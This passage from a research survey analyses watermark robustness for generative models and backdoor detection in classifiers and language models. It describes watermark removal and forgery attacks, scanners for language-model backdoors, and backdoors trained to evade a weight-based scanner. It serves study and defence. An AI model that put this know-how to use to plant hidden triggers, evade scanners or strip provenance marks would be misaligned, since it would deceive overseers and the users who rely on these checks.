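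They also criticise neural detectors for lacking a secret key. In Broken Arrows, the directions and cones are secret, so the owner can publish everything else. A neural detector applies the same learned network to every image, and anyone who obtains that network can calculate how to erase marks or copy them onto other images. This argument is sound, but the experiment doesn't measure how much a secret key helps. With full access, the attacker had the Broken Arrows key and still needed changes ten times larger, so that advantage came from the shape of the boundary.

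The comparison has other limits. It leaves out cropping and rotation, which neural schemes are usually trained to withstand, and payloads, which those schemes were built to carry. The budget of 2,000 queries is a fiftieth of the number Westfeld used on each image.

### A mark that nobody can see

Cryptographers have tried to hide the watermark altogether. Their main tool is the pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code with a secret key. Someone with the key can decode a message even after errors have changed many of the encoded bits. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the encoded strings, called codewords, from random bits.

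Such a code suits image generators that turn a list of random numbers into a picture. The watermarking software makes the signs of those numbers, plus or minus, follow a codeword and leaves their sizes random. To check a picture, the detector estimates the starting numbers from it, reads their signs and decodes them. Because the codeword looks like coin flips, no one without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones.

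The mark can still be easy to remove. An attacker who got the picture from a service that marks every picture knows that it is marked and, because the design is public, that the mark lies in the signs. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, describe how an attacker can exploit this. A starting number close to zero changes sign after a tiny push, so flipping the 10% of signs that need the smallest push takes about a fourteenth of the total change that random noise would need to flip as many.

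*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth et al., 2024) gives a more extreme example, taken from earlier work, in which a language model marks its replies unless the prompt contains a mark. An attacker who makes changes without seeing the model's output will never produce a marked prompt, so the watermark appears robust in tests that use only blind errors. An attacker who can see the output needs just two queries to get an unmarked reply, the first to obtain a marked reply and the second to submit it as a prompt.

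### Attackers who see codewords or query the decoder

Alrabiah and colleagues call a code adaptively robust if it withstands an attacker who can see as many codewords as they like before choosing the errors. They proved that a code by Christ and Gunn has this property. If the code only has to show that a mark is present, it tolerates errors in any share of its bits below one half. No code can do better, because changing half the bits can turn any codeword into noise.

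The limit drops from a half to a quarter when the watermark carries a one-bit message. Two codewords that look random differ in about half their positions, so an attacker can build a string midway between a codeword for 0 and a codeword for 1. This string differs from each codeword in about a quarter of the positions, and no decoder can tell which one it came from.

Alrabiah and colleagues then let the attacker query the decoder too, choosing each query based on earlier answers. They showed how to convert any adaptively robust code that carries one bit into what they call an ideal code, with no loss of error tolerance. An ideal decoder accepts a string only if it is close enough to a codeword the system has already issued. An attacker who has seen those codewords can predict every answer, so they learn nothing about the key no matter how many queries they make. The proof assumes that a standard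 problem in cryptography, learning hidden bits from sums that are sometimes wrong, is hard enough.

The theorem is consistent with the attack on signs because it gives the number of bits an attacker must change, not how much each change damages the picture. If flipping more signs than the code tolerates does little visible damage, the attacker can remove the mark even though the guarantee holds.

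All these results require the key to stay secret, which may be optimistic. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, point out that one practical image watermark hides its key in relations among groups of three bits. An attacker can test every such group, at most about 4.4 trillion candidates for 16,384 starting numbers.

Christ and colleagues built a code that is robust even if the attacker knows the detection key and has unlimited computing power. A company using such a code could let anyone run the detector without making the mark easier to remove. However, the claim that codewords look random rests on a new conjecture, which the researchers show follows from an older one. The guaranteed robustness may also be tiny for text, because it shrinks with the seventh power of the entropy per token. Halving the entropy makes the guarantee about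 128 times weaker.

### How a long-term secret leaks

An earlier defence against the attack on signs applies a secret rotation to the list of starting numbers. The attacker can still recover the rotated list from a picture, but doesn't know which directions in it correspond to individual signs, and so can't tell which changes would flip them most easily. An attacker who only sees marked pictures can provably do no better than add random noise.

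Lee and Chang studied an attacker who can also use the detector, but only in batches, sending all the queries before seeing any answers. This attacker cannot adapt each query to the last answer, but a batch is easier in practice to spread over many accounts than a sequence in which each query has to wait for the one before.

Each item in the batch is the same marked list with a different sample of random noise added. The attacker keeps the noise samples that made the mark disappear. Noise is more likely to do this when it is large along the hidden axes, so the kept samples are spread slightly wider in those directions. A standard statistical method for separating mixed signals can then estimate the axes, and with them the rotation. Because the same rotation protects every picture, the attacker needs to estimate it only once.

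This attack takes many more queries than one on a correlation detector, because a rotation in d dimensions has about d²/2 unknowns, while a direction has about d. Lee and Chang estimate that it takes roughly d² queries, or about 268 million for an image generator with 16,384 starting numbers. They simulated the attack with that many queries on five GPUs in about 23 hours and report that it recovered all the axes to a good approximation.

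Some of the reported accuracy is too high for d² queries. With 4,096 starting numbers, the average match between true and recovered axes was as high as 0.999, where 1 is perfect. But d² yes-or-no answers provide at most two bits for each of the d²/2 unknowns. A match of 0.999 means each unknown is uncertain by only about 4.5% of its typical size, which requires more than four bits. Either the attack used more than d² answers, or the simulation gave it information that the answers did not contain. The lowest match reported for 16,384 numbers, 0.871, requires less than two bits per unknown, so it is possible in principle. A fixed rotation leaks information because every answer depends on it, but recovering it may take more than d² queries.

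### A fresh secret for each image

Lee and Chang's own scheme divides the starting numbers into two halves. For each picture, the software draws a new random number and stores it in the first half as a codeword. This number also determines a one-time rotation, which the software applies to a secret pattern in the second half. A long-term rotation then scrambles the whole list. The detector undoes the long-term rotation, reads the number, rebuilds the one-time rotation and checks the pattern. It answers yes only if both halves pass.

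The long-term rotation would still leak if the detector's answers depended on the first half. To prevent this, the designers let the first half tolerate more errors than the second. For 16,384 numbers, their formula gives a gap of nearly four percentage points. Noise that the attacker cannot aim affects both halves equally, so if it exceeds the first half's tolerance, it has almost certainly exceeded the second's. The answers therefore depend on the one-time rotation, and learning about that rotation doesn't help the attacker with the next picture. When the researchers ran their attack on this scheme, the match between the recovered and true axes was 0.01 or less, about the same as guessing.

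They also prove that if an attacker with batched access may change the starting numbers by a total of ε, the attacker's chance of removing the mark is at most negligibly higher than that of someone who adds random noise of size √2·ε. The factor of √2 arises because the attacker might learn which directions belong to which half and put the whole change into one half. This doubles the change's energy in each dimension of that half, which has the same effect there as spreading noise √2 times larger over all the dimensions. Lee and Chang show that the bound would not hold with a smaller factor.

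The guarantee compares an attack with noise but doesn't establish how much noise the mark can withstand. In the paper's tests, noise about a quarter as large as the starting list removed the mark from 8% of pictures, and the attack that flips the signs requiring the smallest changes did no better. The guarantee also measures changes to the starting numbers, not to the visible picture. The proof doesn't cover attacks that cause errors in the step from the picture back to those numbers, which have only been studied experimentally.

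A more serious gap is that the proof assumes the attacker finishes querying the detector before receiving the picture whose mark they want to remove. Someone who wants to clean a particular picture would naturally query the detector about that picture. By the d² estimate, learning the one-time rotation of its second half would take about 67 million queries, and the attacker would have to repeat this for every new picture. But removing a mark can take far fewer queries than learning the secret behind it, and the theorem sets no minimum for an attacker who already has the picture.

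The proof also doesn't cover attackers who adapt each query to earlier answers. Lee and Chang sketch how such an attacker might learn the one-time rotation for a single picture, then restrict further queries to directions that leave the second half untouched, so that the answers depend on the first half after all. The long-term rotation would then leak as before, with effort that again grows with d². They think a scheme that resists this attacker would probably have to avoid any long-term rotation, but nobody has yet shown how the detector in such a scheme would recover the one-time secret. For now, they rely on limiting access to the detector, which slows an adaptive attacker more than one who sends queries in batches.

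## Is a watermark harder to remove when it carries a longer message?

A longer message usually doesn't make a watermark harder to remove. It divides the watermark's limited capacity among more bits, so each bit is backed by less evidence and can be lost with less damage. Whether the watermark as a whole also becomes easier to hide depends on whether the detector checks for one message that the owner has on file or for any message.

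### One message on file, or four billion possible ones

A detector can also use a multi-bit message to test whether an image is watermarked. It reads the bits from the image and counts how many match the message on file, just as the toy detector counted matches out of 20.

Suppose software hides one bit in each of 256 places in an image, and later editing flips 30% of them. A detector that has the full original pattern still finds about 179 matches, compared with about 128 in an unmarked image. An unmarked image has about one chance in 13 billion of matching that well, so the result is still very strong evidence that the image is marked.

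If the same 256 places carry a 32-bit message, each bit gets eight copies. The decoder takes a majority vote among the copies and settles ties at random. With 30% of the copies flipped, the decoder gets a given bit wrong 12.6% of the time. It recovers all 32 bits with probability 0.874^32, or about 1.3%, and on average it gets about four bits wrong.

If the detector doesn't have the message on file, it also becomes harder to show that the image carries a mark at all. The detector has to search 2^32 possible messages, about 4.3 billion, and accept whichever fits best. In the damaged image, the best-fitting message typically matches in 184 places, slightly more than the true one, because the search also fits some of the errors. But every extra candidate gives an unmarked image another chance to look marked. The search therefore raises the chance that an unmarked image matches as well as the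 damaged one from one in 13 billion to about one in 16,000.

The effect on detection is large. With a false positive rate of one in a million and 30% of the places flipped, the results are:

| What the 256 places carry | Marked images detected | Whole message read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern, on file | 96% | – |
| An unknown 8-bit message, 32 copies of each bit | 74% | 93% |
| An unknown 32-bit message, 8 copies of each bit | 18% | 1.3% |

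Searching for an unknown message weakens the presence test, but the message's length alone does not. If the owner has the 32-bit message on file, no search is needed, so the top row applies again.

A better code than simple repetition could recover more of the long messages, but information theory limits how many bits can get through. A place that flips 30% of the time can carry at most 1 − h(0.3) bits, or about 0.12, where h is the binary entropy. 256 such places can carry at most about 30 bits, so no code could reliably deliver 32 bits through this much damage.

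It is therefore easier for an attacker to break the link between an image and a user account than to hide a pattern that the owner has on file. Flipping about 18% of the places makes the 32-bit message unreadable half the time, while hiding the pattern requires flipping about 35%.

### Longer messages in text

*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* compared text watermarks and found the same pattern, with fewer marked texts detected as the payload grew. In the paper's own scheme, this happens because every token carries every bit of the message. For each bit, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half, and the software favours tokens that are in the correct half for as many bits as possible. One of the plausible next tokens may well match all the bits of a four-bit message, but most candidates match only 28 to 36 bits of a 64-bit message, so even a good choice provides only slight evidence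 for each bit.

In a simplified calculation, the total evidence summed over all the bits stays the same as the message grows, but the random fluctuation in that total grows with the square root of the number of bits. Making the message four times as long therefore halves the signal-to-noise ratio.

The messages themselves were fragile. The researchers embedded 32 bits in texts of 250 to 350 tokens, at settings that barely affected text quality, and then deleted a tenth of the words. The best of seven schemes still recovered 71% of the bits, compared with 50% for guessing, but almost no message was recovered in full. After GPT-5 mini paraphrased the texts, no scheme recovered more than 51% of the bits.

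Embedding the message more reliably can make the watermark harder to detect. One version of the scheme tracks which bits are weakly embedded and favours those in the words that follow. It delivered more complete messages, but the detector found fewer of its texts because no single bit stood out clearly from chance.

The paper also criticises how researchers usually test such schemes. Most earlier studies measured how accurately a decoder reads messages from texts already known to carry one. A decoder produces some message from any text, even one that a person wrote, so these scores don't measure false alarms. One remedy is to add check bits, which must satisfy an arithmetic rule that a random message would probably break. With k check bits, a random message passes about once in 2^k times. Reducing that rate to one in a million takes 20 check bits, which would leave only 12 bits of a 32-bit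 payload for information.

### How SynthID-Image separates the two jobs

Google's image watermark avoids the search by giving detection its own signal. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that the system has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Its detector produces one score for whether a mark is present and separate readings for the bits of the payload. The designers treated detection and payload reading as separate problems during training and made no assumptions about the payload's contents.

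Google separates detection from reading the payload partly for flexibility. The same watermark has to serve many image generators and several partner companies, and the payload can distinguish them without changing the presence test. If a user's number were itself the mark, the detector would have to choose among as many classes as there are users. Google can also skip the decoding when it only needs to know whether an image is marked.

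The separation also helps with damaged images. Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O, the version available to partners, with several other schemes. They applied 30 kinds of everyday edit to 10,000 photographs, at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. Meta's open-source WAM was the only other scheme for which the researchers used a separate presence score. The hardest test combined several edits at their most severe settings.

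| | Detected by its own presence score | Detected by matching the payload on file | Payload bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O, 136 bits | 98% | 92% | 89% |
| WAM, 32 bits | 56% | 36–40% | 72% |

The average SynthID-O image in this test had about 14 wrong bits out of 136. That many errors would ruin an identifier without error correction, yet the detector still found nearly every watermark. The payload-matching figures are optimistic because they depend on the detector knowing which payload to expect.

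The comparison also shows that message length alone doesn't determine which of two different designs is more robust. SynthID-O carries four times as many bits as WAM, yet it survived editing better and left fewer flaws visible to human raters. Within one design, Gowal and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between invisibility, robustness and payload, so a designer who accepts visible damage can have both high robustness and a large payload. StegaStamp, which carries 100 bits, detected every image in some categories of edit, but raters also found the most flaws in its images. Google ran these tests itself, and they cover ordinary editing, not deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

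Gowal and colleagues warn that the bits a neural network reads from an unmarked image usually don't behave like fair coin flips, so a formula that assumes they do, like the one in the worked example above, can misstate the false positive rate. Google instead sets its thresholds by running the detector on real unmarked images. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* found the same kind of fault in two text watermarking schemes, whose published formulas underestimated the false positive rate.

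### Marks that outlast their messages

Deliberate attacks can also destroy a watermark's message but leave the watermark detectable. *PGID* (Duong, Lei and Lau, 2026) tested a removal attack on image watermarks, three of which carried 256-bit messages. In the main tests, on images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, the decoder for one scheme, T2SMark, read only about half the bits correctly after the attack, no better than guessing. The presence test still detected the watermark in 44% to 100% of the images at a false positive rate of one in a million. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026), one form of attack on the WAM watermark made the message unrecoverable but left the watermark detectable in some images.

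The longest attacks on Gaussian Shading, another scheme in Duong and colleagues' test, inverted the message instead of erasing it. Only about 1% of the bits matched the message on file afterward, which is as improbable in an unmarked image as a 99% match. The presence test detected none of these images. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiBRA* that a careful owner uses a two-sided test, which treats either very few or very many matches as evidence of a watermark. Such a test would have flagged them.

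Inversion may also explain why the detection rate for T2SMark rose as the attack went on, from about half the images to all of them. This could happen if the attack pushed the pattern past random towards its opposite and the presence test could recognise that opposite.

Against a two-sided test, an attacker has to bring the share of matching bits close to half. With 256 bits and a false positive rate of one in a million, the image escapes detection only if between 35% and 65% of the bits match. With 1,024 bits, the range narrows to between about 42% and 58%. A longer message therefore gives the attacker a narrower range to hit, provided the owner has the message on file and each bit is as strong as before. However, keeping each bit as strong normally means changing more of the image.

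A message that looks lost may also be recoverable. Duong and colleagues developed a different way to read the image, using the generator to clean up the attacker's changes in repeated small steps. In the main tests, this method brought the detection rate for all four schemes back to at least 97% and read at least 89% of the message bits correctly, usually nearly all. Each test used 100 images altered by an existing attack. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work against an attack designed to defeat it.

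### When half the bits are wrong

Extra copies stop helping once the damage has made each bit random. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved where this limit lies. They consider a mark made of symbols from an alphabet of size q, where q is 2 for ordinary bits. No detector can both reject unmarked content and reliably recognise a damaged mark once an attacker can change more than a share of

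1 − 1/q

of the symbols. That is half the symbols for bits, and three quarters for an alphabet of four.

In the proof, an attacker replaces every symbol with one drawn at random. Each new symbol matches the original with probability 1/q, so the attack changes about 1 − 1/q of the symbols. The result is a random string with no trace of the original, so a detector that rejects random strings will also reject this one and miss the watermark. Tolerating more false alarms does not change the limit, because a detector that flags half of all random strings would still miss about half of the watermarks attacked this way.

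The theorem assumes nothing about the attacker's computing power, and secret keys don't help. It does assume that the watermark is in a string of symbols and that the attacker can corrupt each one independently. Francati and colleagues also show that the limit is exact by giving a simple code that works at any level of damage below it. In this code, the secret key is itself the mark, and the detector accepts any string close enough to the key.

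Redundancy helps when fewer than 50% of a watermark's bits have been flipped, but the number of bit positions needed rises steeply near that limit. With one pattern on file and a false positive rate of one in a million, a detector needs about 140 positions to detect a typical mark with 30% of its bits flipped. It needs about 2,300 at 45% and about 56,000 at 49%, and no number is enough at 50%.

These figures assume random damage and a test only for whether the mark is present. Alrabiah and colleagues' work on pseudorandom codes shows that the limit falls to a quarter of the bits if the mark carries even a one-bit message and the attacker chooses which bits to flip.

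Francati and colleagues also tried ordinary edits on an image watermark built from such a code. The watermark stayed readable after most of them, but one routine edit that hardly changed the picture's appearance flipped close to half of the hidden signs and made the decoder fail in more than a thousand tests. They take this to suggest that the theoretical limit matters in practice.

However, in one picture that they examined closely, 48.07% of the 16,384 signs had flipped, which leaves about 316 more matches than chance would produce. An unmarked picture would match that well only about once in 2.5 million times, so a detector with that picture's pattern on file could still have recognised it. But the scheme draws a new pattern for every picture, so the owner would have to store them all, and in a search of a billion stored patterns, about 400 would match this well by chance.

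### Removal without the detector

Limiting access to the detector does nothing against an attacker who never uses it. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that such an attacker can defeat any watermark, whatever its payload, under certain assumptions. They distinguish weak watermarks, which resist a specified set of changes, from strong ones, which nobody with limited computing power can remove without clearly lowering the quality of the content. Their theorem says that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two abilities:

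- The attacker can judge whether a candidate text or image answers the original prompt as well as the marked one does.
- The attacker can make small random changes that keep the quality up reasonably often, and a manageable number of these changes can lead to practically any good answer. Mathematicians call this rapid mixing.

A detector with few false positives can flag only a small share of all the good answers to a prompt. If an attacker makes enough random changes to a watermarked answer while keeping it as good, the result has almost nothing to do with the original, so it almost certainly lies outside that small share. The new answer doesn't have to mean the same as the old one, since someone who cheats on an essay, for example, only needs a text that earns the same grade.

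Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks. For each watermark, the average detection score fell below the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. When GPT-4 compared the texts that had lost their watermark with the originals, it preferred the originals only slightly, with average scores of −0.07 to −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, doubt that real attackers have either ability. To test for rapid mixing, they edited texts step by step, in some cases 1,000 times, and asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. The models could only have guessed if the edits had mixed well, but they chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, although the hardest cases needed a stronger model. The researchers also compared automatic judges of quality with people. The best judge reached an F1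 score of 77%, where 100% would mean complete agreement. The attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts, or about 10% after human reviewers excluded texts whose quality had dropped.

The mixing test sets a stricter standard than an attacker has to meet, because an essay can lose every trace of the watermark and still reveal where it came from through its subject and structure. The removal rates are better evidence because they measure what the attacker wants. But they cover only one family of attacks, guided by models from early 2025. Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve. Milis and colleagues tested a rephrasing attack on a different watermark, and it usually succeeded even without feedback. Harel-Canada and colleagues also concede that the question matters only if the attacker's own model is clearly weaker than the watermarked one.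 An attacker with an equally good unwatermarked model can generate a fresh answer instead.

Image watermarks have done worse. Bulychev and colleagues tested eight schemes against an attacker who had no secret key, made no queries and had no access to the detector's internals. The complete attack lowered the share of correctly read bits by between 25% and 48%. The error-correcting codes in several popular schemes fail once that share falls below about 90–92%, so the redundancy built into the messages was not enough to recover them.

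In their results, whether a watermark carried a message didn't predict whether it survived. Under the most damaging version of the attack for each scheme, detection fell almost to zero for Tree-Ring, which carries no message, and for StegaStamp, which carries one. ZoDiac, which carries no message, and RoSteALS, which carries one, both stayed detectable in at least half of the images.

In *MARKNULL* (2026), Cao, Li and colleagues report another no-query attack, which reduced the average share of correct bits to 53.14% across nine image schemes. However, Ye and colleagues warn that the detector could still flag individual images when the average is near 50%, for example if some messages are intact and others inverted.

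### Does redundancy give the mark away?

Copies that help the owner find a damaged mark might also help an attacker locate it. *Robust Watermarks Leak* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a general problem. Designers make neural watermarks robust by training them on images with simulated damage, and the paper says this training makes the mark stronger or makes it cover more of the image. An image can hold only a limited amount of change that nobody notices, and a mark that needs more than that extends into features where it leaves traces.

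The researchers looked for such traces by running images with a robust watermark through a general-purpose image-recognition network. Some of the network's internal features showed patterns that were invisible to the eye and similar across images. An attack based on this finding needed only one marked image and no queries. The researchers report a 60% gain over earlier methods in success at removing marks and a 51% gain at forging them.

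The attack is good evidence that robust marks can leak, but weaker evidence that redundancy is the cause. The search for traces covered marks from a robust scheme, without a less redundant version of the same mark for comparison, and a pattern that recurred from image to image made the marks detectable. Pseudorandom codes are also highly redundant, yet their codewords look random without the key. Redundancy seems dangerous when the copies are recognisable, which a designer can avoid by varying the pattern. Gowal and colleagues, for instance, train SynthID-Image so that each mark depends on its image.

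### What a payload is good for

Payloads are still useful because they do jobs that a bare presence test can't, most obviously attribution, which means tracing a file to the company, model or account that produced it. Even a badly damaged message can help if investigators have a short list of suspects. In the worked example, with a 32-bit message and 30% of the places flipped, reading the message from scratch works 1.3% of the time. But if the company suspects one of 100 accounts, it can test only those 100 messages. It would then link about 82% of such images to the right account, still with a false positive rate of one in a million.

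Partial readings can also help. The scheme in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* gives a separate confidence level for each bit. If eight bits of an account number are certain and the rest are noise, the company can still rule out all but about one account in 256.

Payloads can make forgery harder, but not on their own. Check bits stop an attacker who makes up a random message, but not one who copies a genuine mark, because the copy includes valid check bits. In Duong and colleagues' main forgery tests, which put copied marks on unrelated pictures, the decoder read at least 99.7% of the copied bits correctly for two of the three schemes with 256-bit messages. Their new reading method reduced the acceptance of forged images in these tests to between 0% and 14%, while still accepting at least 93% of genuine ones. With a different image generator, it accepted up to 27% of the forgeries.

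A payload protects better against forgery when it is tied to a particular picture. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the provider store a compact description of each picture it generates and accept a mark only if the payload is correct and the picture resembles one on record.

The last use is key rotation, which means replacing secret keys from time to time so that a leaked key does limited harm. Gowal and colleagues discuss the closely related problem of watermark versions. A provider can update its detector at any time, but pictures already in circulation keep their old marks, so the detector has to recognise every version ever released. Trying each old key in turn raises the false positive rate, just as searching through messages does. With 100 keys and a false positive rate of one in a million for each, the overall rate is almost one in 10,000.

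A version number in the payload would identify which key the detector should use. But the detector has to read that number before it can select the key, so the number has to be encoded the same way through every rotation. That encoding becomes a long-term secret, which repeated queries can gradually expose.

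## What happens when a backdoor or its defence depends on a single pattern?

With a watermark, the defender hides a secret pattern and the attacker searches for it. Backdoors usually reverse these roles, because the attacker chooses the trigger and the defender has to find it.

A backdoor has only two outcomes, normal or hidden behaviour, but its trigger can be much more complex than a single sticker or word. It can be a topic, a writing style or a combination of phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites triggers made of short strings scattered across a conversation, and a backdoor triggered by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples) rather than by an input.

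Defenders also plant triggers. Model owners use them to recognise stolen copies of their models, and a defence based on "trapdoors" used them to catch attackers. In these cases, it is the attacker who searches for the trigger.

### Reconstructing a small trigger

An attacker normally has to change a lot of each picture to make a road-sign classifier mistake every kind of sign for a speed-limit sign. If the classifier has a backdoor, a small sticker is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) used this difference to find triggers in image classifiers.

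The defender needs the model and some clean images. For each label, the defender's software looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to more than 99% of the images. A patch has a pattern, Δ, and a mask, m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 for none to 1 for all. A pixel x becomes

(1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The software adjusts m and Δ together to minimise

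classification error + λ·|m|

where |m| is the sum of the mask's values and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The defender then checks whether one label has a much smaller patch than the others.

Suppose a classifier has nine labels, and the smallest patches cover 12, 70, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 110 and 115 pixels. The median is 90, and the median distance from it is 10. Wang and colleagues multiply that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction, to get 14.8. The label with the 12-pixel patch is 78 pixels from the median, so its anomaly index is 78/14.8, or 5.3. They treat an unusually small patch with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. If the attacker had used a trigger that needed 65 pixels, the index would have been only 1.7.

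In the main tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The method was less precise in identifying the label the attacker had chosen. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged the correct label and 23 others.

A reconstructed trigger may also differ from the original. In one face-recognition model, the attacker's trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the method found a patch of about 311 pixels, in a different place, that worked as well. The patch was enough to expose the backdoor but not always to remove it. When Wang and colleagues disabled the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed patch, that patch's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the model to ignore the patch cut the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

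### Which changes defeat the search

A more complicated pattern didn't help the attacker. Wang and colleagues replaced their white square trigger with a square of randomly coloured pixels and still detected the backdoor in all four models they tried. A colour square of four by four pixels can have 2^384 different patterns, but the search doesn't involve guessing among them. It uses the model's responses to adjust a pattern until it works, and detection then depends on the pattern's size.

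Larger triggers helped hide the backdoor. On road-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the infected label stopped standing out once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. Planting many backdoors also hid them from the outlier test, because small patches were no longer unusual. The test became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 labels were infected, although the software still reconstructed the triggers correctly.

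Nine triggers for the same label were less effective. One run of the method found only one of them, but three rounds of finding a trigger and retraining the model brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to detect by accepting that it will work less reliably. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), attackers evaded Neural Cleanse on a digit classifier by giving up 10–30% of their attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the hidden behaviour. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to adapt. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) tested Neural Cleanse on a small, simple trigger that it should have found, and it failed on all but one combination of network and dataset. In deeper networks, the patch it reconstructed looked more like the target class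 than like the trigger.

Triggers without a fixed shape are even harder to find. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier methods assume a static pattern and so miss triggers such as a change of image style. A style change alters each picture differently, so there may be no single small patch for the software to find.

### Scanning language models

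A language model has no short list of labels to work through, and its input consists of separate tokens, which software can't adjust by tiny amounts as it can pixels. Trying every token is possible but slow, and trying phrases takes much longer. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million runs of the model, while testing every ordered pair of those tokens on the same number of prompts takes 86 billion.

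Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by extracting training data from the model itself, because language models tend to memorise the examples that installed a backdoor. They prompt the model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, collect 510 outputs and pick out fragments that keep recurring. They rank these fragments by their effects inside the model and on its output, then test whether any of the top ten changes the model's behaviour.

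This scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had been trained to repeat a fixed sentence when they saw a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is a good result, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time.

False alarms matter because real backdoors are probably rare. Tests often use equal numbers of poisoned and clean models, including some in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Suppose instead that ten models in a public collection of 10,000 have backdoors. A scanner that finds 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would raise about 109 alarms, of which only about nine would be correct.

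A defender using the scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work, and in one small model a single token from it activated the backdoor about half the time. They note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and that they designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers.

A trigger based on meaning leaves fewer recurring fragments. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the trigger, and that one would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the sampling idea and used simpler prompting than the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead started from the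 hidden behaviour and tried to work back to a meaning-based trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Finding a trigger or finding a jailbreak

A phrase that makes a model misbehave may not be the attacker's trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried several ways of recovering the triggers. Methods that gradually optimised a prompt never found a trigger, but instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that would get harmful answers with or without a backdoor.

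Trying candidates one by one worked better. The planted trigger was the most effective candidate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates, so this measures only whether a defender would recognise it if they came across it. Ranking first is also weak evidence in some cases. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the answer from "unsafe" to "safe".

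This makes it harder to interpret *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), which reports garbled strings that look nothing like the planted triggers but work almost as well, with an average success rate less than five percentage points lower. The strings may be other ways into the same backdoor, like the small patches Neural Cleanse found, or they may be ordinary jailbreaks. Testing them on a clean copy of the model would help to distinguish the two, but a defender often doesn't have one.

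Defenders who can only send prompts have an even harder task. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that feeds a model's output back to it as the next prompt. The method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. On clean models, it raised false alarms in two of 1,185 rounds (0.17%). Both came from the same model, so the false alarm rate per model is much higher than the rate per round.

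### A scanner against an attacker who knows it

Khilar (2026) tested a scanner against attackers who adapt in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Without running the suspect model, the scanner compares its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with those of the original model and several harmlessly fine-tuned versions. It then ranks every token by how unusually strong an effect the changes have on it. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. After a correction for differences in training, the scanner flagged none of six clean models.

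Khilar then trained backdoors to keep the scanner's score low. Recovery fell to zero, while the triggers still worked every time and the models stayed as accurate as before on normal inputs. The weights still contained the evidence. In all eight models, the trigger ranked first at one or more of the places the scanner reads, but another token scored higher elsewhere and ranked first overall, so an auditor would need to know which place to trust. These were small models trained on an artificial task, so the 14 out of 14 result may not carry over to large ones.

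### What a richer trigger costs the attacker

An attacker wants the backdoor to activate whenever the trigger is present and never otherwise. Using several words together as the trigger helps with both. *Lethe* (2025) notes that requiring every part of a trigger to be present sharply reduces accidental activation, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured the effect. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) found that triggers based on broader features of the text were much less precise.

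| Trigger | Activates when present | Activates when absent |
|---|---|---|
| One word | over 94% | 0.8–1.2% |
| Two words together | over 94% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Statistical pattern across many words | 89% | 9% |
| Sentence structure | 84% | 12% |
| Writing style | 76% | 18% |

The results for word triggers and broader triggers come from different experiments, so only large differences between them are informative. A backdoor that activates on 18% of innocent inputs is likely to be noticed without a scanner, so an attacker who wants a trigger with no fixed wording may have to accept a higher risk of accidental discovery.

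The two trigger words also don't act as independent checks. If each had an independent 1% chance of activating the backdoor by accident, both would do so only 0.01% of the time. The measured rate was 20 to 30 times higher, perhaps because related words tend to appear together or because one word is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor.

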